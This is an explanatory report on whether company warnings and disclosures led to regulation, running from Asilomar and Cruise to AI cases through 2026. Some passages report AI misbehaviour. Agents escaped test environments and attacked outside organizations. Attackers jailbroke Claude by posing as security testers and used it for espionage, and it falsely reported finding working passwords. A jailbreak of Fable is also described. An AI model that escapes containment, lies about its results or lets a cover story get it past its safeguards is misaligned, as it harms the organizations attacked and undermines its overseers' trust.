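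About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the research could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. They also agreed that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The guidelines that the NIH issued in June 1976 followed the same principle but were in some respects stricter than the Asilomar proposals. An institution that ignored the guidelines could lose its NIH funding.

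The link between warning and regulation is unusually clear in this case. The scientists' warning triggered government action, since they asked for a committee and got one within three months. It also shaped the content of that action, since the official rules that came later followed their scheme.

It may also have helped to delay stronger rules. In 1977, members of Congress introduced several bills that would have put recombinant DNA research under federal law. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that the NIH funded, so private companies could choose whether to follow them, and many did. Scientists' evidence that the risks were smaller than they had feared also weakened the case for a law, so the guidelines were not the only reason the bills failed.

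Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, unwilling to leave the matter to Harvard and the NIH, halted some of the research in 1976 and had a panel of residents review it. The NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it funded the research whose dangers it was judging.

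The organizers had also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, which many outsiders cared about at least as much. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argue that this made a political question look like a technical one that only experts could settle. The organizers defended the limit by saying that a meeting of a few days could agree on containment but not on the future of human genetics. The results support them on safety, since the feared outbreaks did not happen and the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated, but don't address the complaint about the questions they left out.

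### A company punished for an incomplete report

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, won permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

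Cruise told officials about the crash the next day but did not clearly tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about it. Staff had planned to play the full video in meetings with regulators instead of explaining what it showed. Connection problems disrupted some of the showings, and staff did not describe the part that officials might have missed. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The video that journalists saw ended before the dragging began.

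California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging, which it learned about from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. It did not find that staff had set out to deceive them, but the authorities still took action against Cruise.

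| Date | Authority | Action | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, because the vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety | None |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | Approved a settlement over the information Cruise had withheld | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order over incomplete crash reports, with extra reporting duties | $1.5 million |
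| November 2024 | US Justice Department | Deferred prosecution agreement, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

All three payments, about $2.1 million in total, were for Cruise's failures to report, not for the crash itself, which another driver had started. The DMV gave two reasons for suspending Cruise's permits, so it is harder to tell how much the reporting failures contributed to the suspension. A full report might not have saved the permits, since Arizona stopped Uber's self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, without accusing Uber of hiding anything.

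The suspension was probably a much heavier penalty than the payments, because it stopped Cruise's driverless service in its main market. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the following month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

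### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Like the biologists of 1974, AI companies know more about their technology than the government does and have been the first to describe some of its dangers. But most of those biologists depended on public money, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. Frontier developers rely on investors and customers, so they are more like the private firms that the NIH guidelines did not bind. They also compete with one another much harder than university laboratories do.

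Officials also have no equivalent of the EPA's inspection records for AI developers. The EPA could compare a company's report with years of visits and citations, and self-reports predicted improvement only at facilities with clean records. No agency has inspected AI developers for long enough to know which have clean records. Embedded evaluators could begin to build that history if they reported to a regulator or published their findings. Until then, officials have little basis for trusting one company's disclosures more than another's.

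The near miss at Dulles has a close parallel in AI. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments in 2026 and attacked outside organizations, so each company could have learned from the other's mistakes. A neutral body like NASA could collect accounts of such incidents and of near misses. But anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. One pilot's report is hard to pick out among thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of an unusual model or test might be enough to identify the company. Employers could also often guess which employee had written a report. The law would therefore have to give those who report much of the protection that pilots get from anonymity.

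When an AI system harms an outsider, the developer's position is more like Cruise's. The victim has its own records, and several authorities may ask about the same event and compare the answers, so an incomplete account is risky. But Cruise also had a specific duty to report crashes and needed permits to operate, so California could take its driverless cars off the road while federal agencies were still investigating. US developers generally need no permit to release a model, so authorities lack that quick penalty for a misleading report.

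## Did company warnings before 2026 lead to government action?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it had built a language model too risky to publish. It had no duty to report this and, unlike Cruise, held no permit that the government could revoke. Over the next seven years, AI companies issued warnings, a data breach notice and an account of foreign spying. Governments' responses ranged from no action to an order that took ChatGPT offline across Italy.

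### GPT-2 and the first warning about misuse

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, which could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, and released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It also suggested that governments monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress more systematically.

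In May 2019 OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release. The first public version was 8% the size of the full model and the next about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review, and outside researchers studied the full model in the meantime. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had built a copy of the whole model. OpenAI published the full model in November.

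There is no public record of an authority opening an inquiry, issuing an order or writing a rule because of GPT-2. The closest to an official response was a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, where OpenAI's policy director testified. But the hearing was about manipulated media in general, and a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had caused much of the concern.

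An agency would have had little basis for acting, because GPT-2 had harmed no one, OpenAI had broken no law, and no regulator was responsible for text generators. The five copies also meant that an order against OpenAI alone would not have kept the technology from spreading. The warning did influence other developers, some of whom released their own copies in stages.

### The ChatGPT leak and the Italian order

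On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI fixed it the same day and then found that the bug had also exposed payment details. Benzinga's *ChatGPT's March 20 Outage* reports that this affected 1.2% of the paid subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI emailed the people affected and published an explanation, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, in which it apologized for falling short of users' expectations. Six days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

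The order does not mention the leak. It starts from "numerous media interventions concerning the functioning of the ChatGPT service", in the unofficial translation in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*. The Garante then gives four other grounds:

- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting and using their data.
- It had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
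- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

These grounds correspond to five articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The article on reporting data breaches is not one of them. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) states that the order cited the leak, but PPC Land may have relied on the Garante's press release. That release, which Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reproduces in English, mentions the leak, including the exposure of both conversations and payment information.

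The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali later fined OpenAI. According to its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), it opened the inquiry on its own initiative after press reports about the bug, which OpenAI then confirmed. The press reports therefore prompted the inquiry, not OpenAI's notice. The notice did supply evidence, since the payment details in the press release came from OpenAI's own investigation.

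The Garante might well have acted against ChatGPT without the leak. All four grounds had existed since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In February 2023 the Garante had issued a similar order against the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, after press reports and its own tests. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation of ChatGPT on 4 April because of a complaint about the use of personal data without consent, according to Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023). The leak best explains why the Italian order came at the end of March rather than months later.

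OpenAI responded by withdrawing ChatGPT from Italy, though Sam Altman said the company believed it was following all privacy laws (WilmerHale, *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April, and the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven by 30 April, including explaining how it used personal data for training, letting people object to that use and asking Italian users their age. The other two required it to plan a stronger age check and run an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the nine dealt with the security failure that had caused the leak. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and Italians regained access that day.

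### How the fine treated OpenAI's own reports

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of that, €9 million was for the training data, the missing information and the missing age checks, and €5.68 million was for not running the media campaign as ordered. The remaining €320,000, about 2% of the total, was for not reporting the leak to the Garante.

OpenAI had reported the leak to Ireland's data protection authority, but not to Italy's, the Garante. It did so on 23 March 2023, within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, and gave the number of people potentially affected in each country, including 440 in Italy. OpenAI was about to set up a subsidiary in Ireland, and it said it had assumed that the Irish authority would pass the information on. The Garante replied that OpenAI should have notified it directly, because the company had no base in the EU at the time of the leak.

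The Garante rated this violation as minor, counting in OpenAI's favour the Irish report, the small number of Italians affected and the quick repair. But it also used OpenAI's emails to users against the company. The GDPR requires a company to warn individuals only when a breach puts them at high risk, so the Garante inferred that OpenAI itself had judged the risk to be high. OpenAI answered that the risk was not high and that it had sent the emails voluntarily. Companies that expect regulators to draw this inference have some reason to tell their users less.

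A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. The Irish authority took on this role for OpenAI on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The judge disagreed, because the case was still open when the Irish authority took over (Tribunale di Roma (2026)). She did not decide whether OpenAI should have reported the leak to the Garante, or whether any of the other accusations were correct. The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

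### The warnings of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go quite wrong. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence if a developer broke safety standards. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it.

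Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded publicly to the statement the next day, saying his government was looking at the matter very carefully. A week later he announced a summit on AI safety, which took place that November. His government also set up an institute to test advanced models. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

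The warnings probably influenced the summit's emphasis on extreme risks, but Sunak had already discussed such risks with the heads of the three companies on 24 May. The British institute relied on companies' cooperation and could not compel it. The statement initially had little influence on the EU's AI Act, since the Commission had proposed the law in April 2021. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman had asked for.

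The order of events in Washington suggests that the May warnings did not trigger what followed. Vice President Kamala Harris called the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House on 4 May, twelve days before Altman testified. ChatGPT's popularity had already made AI a political subject, and the administration had published a set of AI principles in October 2022.

### Promises based on existing practice

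On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The table compares the main promises with what some of the companies were already doing.

| Commitment | Earlier practice | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders test models for dangers before release | OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for problems in GPT-4, and Anthropic had published research on such testing | A promise to do this for all major new models, without a common standard for the tests |
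| Publish models' abilities, limits and risks | OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023 | Regular publication for major releases |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Companies already had commercial reasons to prevent theft | Little; Meta could still publish its weights |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | OpenAI had started paying for reports of security bugs in April, but not for jailbreaks | Coverage of flaws in the AI systems themselves |
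| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Mostly informal contacts | A standing forum, which four of the companies founded five days later |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | OpenAI's image generator added a small visible mark that users could crop out | More durable marking, though not for text |

Much of the list therefore described what the most careful companies already did. Companies that had published less had more to do, and nearly all companies needed new technical work to keep the promise to mark content. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already available. No authority could fine a company just for breaking a promise, and companies later kept them unevenly.

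The promises did not delay executive action. President Biden said at the July announcement that he would also use his own powers, and on 30 October he signed Executive Order 14110. The order made part of the promise to share information a legal duty. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights, and their safety test results.

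The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. No model then on the market was publicly known to exceed the general threshold. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered models that could evade human control through deception, a risk close to what the companies had warned about.

Company researchers had some influence on these details. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had recommended that developers report to regulators and given 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold. The White House presented the order as building on the voluntary commitments. But President Biden had other sources of concern. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had become more worried after watching a *Mission: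 Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain.

The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never adopted it. Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party's platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation, so the revocation had little to do with the companies' disclosures.

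### What companies told legislators about specific bills

While AI companies were asking for regulation in general, some objected to particular proposals. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act. The main one was a paper OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022, before it released ChatGPT. European legislators were considering treating general-purpose models as high-risk regardless of how they were used, which would have subjected them to strict requirements. OpenAI argued that its model at the time, GPT-3, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it for risky purposes.

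In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Eight days later, he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within two days. He wanted licences for models much more powerful than GPT-3, so the two positions were not strictly contradictory, but OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future models while resisting them for the products it was selling.

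The version the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk, and gave their developers separate duties. OpenAI got much of what it had wanted, but Google and Microsoft had argued for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

California's bill SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, came closer to what the companies' warnings seemed to call for. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

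OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should set the rules and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Two former OpenAI employees pointed out in an open letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. OpenAI's preference for federal rules matched Altman's Senate testimony, but Congress was not close to passing any, so without the bill there would be no such law for the time being.

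Anthropic first asked for the bill to be changed so that the state would penalize developers mainly after their models had caused serious harm, and it objected to a proposed new agency. Legislators dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

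California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, so it could miss smaller models that were equally dangerous and burden large ones used for harmless tasks. He did not rely on any company's incident report or test result. A year later, a narrower California law, SB 53, required large developers to publish the kind of safety plan that several already had.

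### An espionage campaign with named methods and real victims

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published its report on the Claude Code espionage campaign, calling the group behind it GTG-1002. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. They got around Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was running defensive tests for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a few decisions at important points. Claude also slowed the attackers down by claiming to have found working passwords when the passwords did not work.

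Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details other organizations needed to check whether the same group had attacked them. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the warning by writing that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that companies seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him.

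On 26 November, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee and two colleagues wrote to Amodei asking him to testify about the campaign, and their letter cited Anthropic's report. For the hearing on 17 December, Anthropic sent the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The company's disclosure almost certainly prompted the request, because the committee had no other public account of the operation. But the hearing also covered cloud services and quantum computing, and the committee invited other technology companies.

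Congress had passed no law in response by the end of the year. On 11 December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. Federal policy was thus moving away from new restrictions even as the committee prepared its hearing. Intelligence agencies may have acted secretly on what Anthropic had told the authorities privately.

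Congress's response to the GTG-1002 report seems to have depended on how the group used AI. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using their models, but that report seems to have led to no comparable request from Congress. Those groups mostly used AI to look things up, translate and fix code, whereas GTG-1002 used it to carry out its attacks.

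### Which disclosures had an effect

Public authorities most clearly cited company disclosures about specific events, the ChatGPT leak and the espionage campaign. Companies most visibly influenced the wording of rules in the White House commitments and the executive order, where officials could copy existing practice.

| Disclosure | Did an authority cite it? | Did it shape a text? | What followed |
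|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 warning, 2019 | No known case | No | No government action |
| Notice of the ChatGPT leak, 2023 | The Garante mentioned the leak in its press release and discussed OpenAI's notices in the fine decision, but not in the March order | No; the nine conditions dealt with other problems | An order that the leak probably hastened, and a fine that a court annulled |
| Warnings of May 2023 | Yes, by Sunak and von der Leyen | Probably the agenda of the British summit | No licensing agency |
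| Testing and publication practices, 2023 | The White House presented the companies' commitments as a basis for its order | Yes, the commitments and parts of Executive Order 14110 | A reporting duty that Trump revoked in January 2025 |
| GTG-1002 report, 2025 | Yes, by members of a House committee | No | A request to testify and a hearing |

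## Did Anthropic's warnings lead to the US order against its models in June 2026?

On 10 June 2026, Amodei published an essay asking for the US government to have the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe AI models. Two days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The table lists the company's and the government's actions that year side by side.

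| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Refuses the Pentagon's contract terms | Tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models |
| April | Announces Mythos Preview but withholds it from the public | White House chief of staff meets Amodei |
| May to early June | Gives more organizations access, some of them abroad | Approves a list of recipients, then considers export controls |
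| 2 June | | Trump signs an executive order on testing advanced models |
| Early June | Publishes *When AI builds itself* | No known response |
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a system card | Raises no objection, according to a source close to Anthropic |
| 10 June | Amodei publishes his essay | No known response |
| 12 June | Takes both models offline | Issues an export control directive |
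| 30 June to 1 July | Restores access | Lifts the controls |

### The model that Anthropic held back

Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown security flaws in software, including code that experts had examined for decades, and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company coordinated with US security agencies and first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before hackers exploited them. About 40 more US software companies received access later.

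This disclosure concerned a particular model's ability, unlike a general warning. It was also good advertising, and foreign governments and businesses soon asked for access.

Officials reacted within weeks. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported on 17 April that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, would meet Amodei about the model. The White House later called the meeting productive, according to *White House chief of staff meets with Anthropic CEO* (AM 920 The Answer). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, mainly because hackers could use such a model to threaten the financial system.

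The meeting also eased a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides gave starkly different accounts of a discussion during their talks about a hypothetical nuclear strike on the United States. After the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a step it had never taken against a US business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

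Meanwhile, the White House was arguing over whether to test advanced models before their release. The Daily Beast reports that officials and AI companies had agreed on a plan, but David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, persuaded the president to call off the 21 May signing hours before it was due. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Gulf News, *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*). Participation was voluntary for companies.

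The Mythos disclosure probably helped bring this order about. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Bessent was early to warn about Mythos and later helped get the order signed. His role links the disclosure to the order, although he may have had other reasons for supporting it.

### Three publications in nine days

In early June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems taking over more of the work of developing their successors. The company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. It added that if the trend held, AI systems could manage tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

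*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes the company as calling for a coordinated slowdown across the industry. Some headlines exaggerated this into a call for a "global freeze". The regulatory measures that Amodei listed a few days later included neither a slowdown nor a freeze.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected users. Anthropic warned in the system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. At the launch Anthropic also acknowledged that someone would probably find a way around Fable's safeguards eventually.

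The next day Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that Mythos Preview had proved beyond doubt that AI models were now of strategic importance to nations. He proposed that AI regulation follow the example of the FAA, which certifies aircraft:

- Qualified outsiders would have to test models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
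- The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".
- Developers would have to report safety incidents promptly and protect their model weights from theft.

Amodei had earlier favoured laws that only required companies to publish information. He argued that the dangers had been too uncertain for stricter rules at the time, and that Mythos had changed this.

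### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak that, by their account, gave access to information useful in a cyberattack, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that he also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

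At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, but did not say what the threat was. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have tried to persuade Anthropic before giving it a deadline.

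Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei phoned him that night after realizing that the new controls would force Anthropic to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official who spoke to Axios. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or re-exporting the two models, or transferring them within the United States, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties.

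Under US export law, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign engineer at Anthropic's headquarters could therefore not have used Fable without a licence. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the same problem would arise if a customer had built Fable into its software and a foreign employee used that software.

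Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users, so it could either risk breaking the law many times a day or turn the models off for everyone, including Americans.

The National Law Review article calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The law fits such a model poorly. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that officials designed the rules for separate transfers of an identifiable item, such as a file. Fable's users received answers, not the model itself, and it is unclear whether the export would be the model's weights, each answer or the ability behind it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He doubted that the law covered publicly available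 AI systems. The letter also raised a free speech question, because courts have given published computer code some protection.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

Officials and Anthropic agreed that Amazon's report had set off the events of 12 June, but disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It added that recalling models for such narrow findings would "essentially halt" new releases by every frontier developer.

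Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, replied for the administration on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to deal with the problem. Anthropic had argued that the problem was small, however, and officials may have taken that as a refusal.

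Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. On 14 June, more than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Moussouris, called on the government in a letter to lift the controls. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, they argued that several other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could find the same flaws, and that the controls deprived defenders of good tools while Chinese developers were only months behind.

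The experts have a strong case that the demonstrated jailbreak added little danger, since other models freely offer what it produced. But the demonstration covered only a few flaws, and officials feared that the same method could unlock more of Mythos's abilities. A US official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests. The government has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether they justified the order.

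### Other explanations for the order

Some officials accused Anthropic of ignoring the executive order of 2 June. One complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to "honor" it. But the order was voluntary, and it gave officials 60 days to work out which models needed extra scrutiny. Fable came out after seven days, when there was not yet a process for Anthropic to complete, though the company could have waited for one. Anthropic answered that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, whereas another source close to the company said only that officials had not objected. Government testers had also looked for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch.

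Officials had begun worrying about China earlier. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review, reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more already had it. When officials got the names, they found a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access, but the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency still pressed for export controls. Others in the administration prevented this until Amazon called.

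In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a single unnamed source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos and feared that China would copy the model. The source may have meant the Korean company. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

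Concern about foreign access would explain why the government chose export controls. A jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal, so restricting only foreigners would be an odd response to one. But Lutnick reportedly wanted the models offline for everyone, which fits the fear of a jailbreak better. The two concerns probably reinforced each other, with the Korean episode making officials ready to use export controls and Amazon's report ending their disagreement.

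It is harder to judge how much the Pentagon dispute contributed. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection. The Defense Department pressed for controls while Anthropic was suing it, but other agencies did too, including the CIA. One official told the Washington Post that the affair had united rival factions in the administration against Anthropic. That suggests a lack of goodwill, which may explain why the company got 90 minutes rather than a week, even if the dispute did not cause the order.

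Almost everyone who described these events stood to gain from their version, and many did so anonymously. The letter might have answered the question, but according to Anthropic it gave no details of the security concern.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington on Sunday 14 June. One official complained that the administration had asked for them on Friday morning, and took the delay as a sign that the company did not see an emergency. Anthropic said its senior technical staff had met online with the government throughout the weekend.

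According to the Washington Post's sources, officials at first wanted a full account of everyone who had received Mythos and safeguards on Fable that nobody could get around. Anthropic and many outside experts thought the second demand was impossible to meet, since every known safeguard has some weakness. By 18 June the two sides were discussing a deal that would restore access and create a shared method for judging which jailbreaks were dangerous.

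Anthropic at first believed that it had already solved the problem and needed only small adjustments. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, disagreed and made the company do more. Agency heads then gave their approval one by one. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. The models came back the next day. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the department never explained why it had imposed the controls.

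The terms are known only in outline. The US official who described the talks to Axios did not say what Anthropic had changed, and it was still unclear when organizations in allied countries would get the models. The agencies also had not agreed on a procedure or timetable for the next company with a similar model.

That company was OpenAI, whose latest model, GPT-5.6, was on hold on 3 July while the company held daily technical talks with the government. But OpenAI received no public order like Anthropic's, and GPT-5.5 stayed on the market even though Anthropic and the security experts said it could find the same flaws. Officials' stated reason for the difference was that they regarded Mythos as more dangerous than any other released model. They told Axios that any model at its level or above would have to go through the administration. On that view, the government treated OpenAI's new model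 much like Anthropic's, except that it intervened before the release. OpenAI also had the advantage of seeing what happened when Anthropic released first.

### Did any official cite the warnings?

No official has publicly cited *When AI builds itself*, the system card or Amodei's essay as a reason for the directive. If the Washington Post's sources are right that discussion of export controls began weeks before 12 June, the three publications could not have started it.

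Sacks came closest to using Anthropic's words against it. In his post of 13 June, the day after the order, he wrote that the company had always said safety must come first, and accused it of now putting its consumer model ahead of safety. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be "regulated as a cyberweapon", in Tom's Hardware's paraphrase. He argued that a way around the safeguards on a cyberweapon had to be serious. But his main point was that Anthropic was inconsistent, and he did not claim that its warnings had prompted the government to act.

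An unnamed official also complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released Fable anyway. Anthropic had warned of this risk at the launch, but the official did not mention that statement, and anyone who works with AI models knows that jailbreaks are possible.

Amodei's essay does not seem to have shaped the directive either. Both concern the power to stop a model, but Amodei had asked for tests by qualified outsiders, a new law and protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic received a 90-minute deadline and a letter without details. In its statement that night, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected to this way of doing it.

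The April disclosure is more likely to have led to the order. Bessent was in charge of the response to Mythos because of the danger Anthropic had described, so White House officials sent Jassy to him. They also judged Fable by what Mythos could do. Without the April disclosure, Amazon's report would have described a minor flaw in a new chatbot, and might not have reached anyone who could act on it that day.

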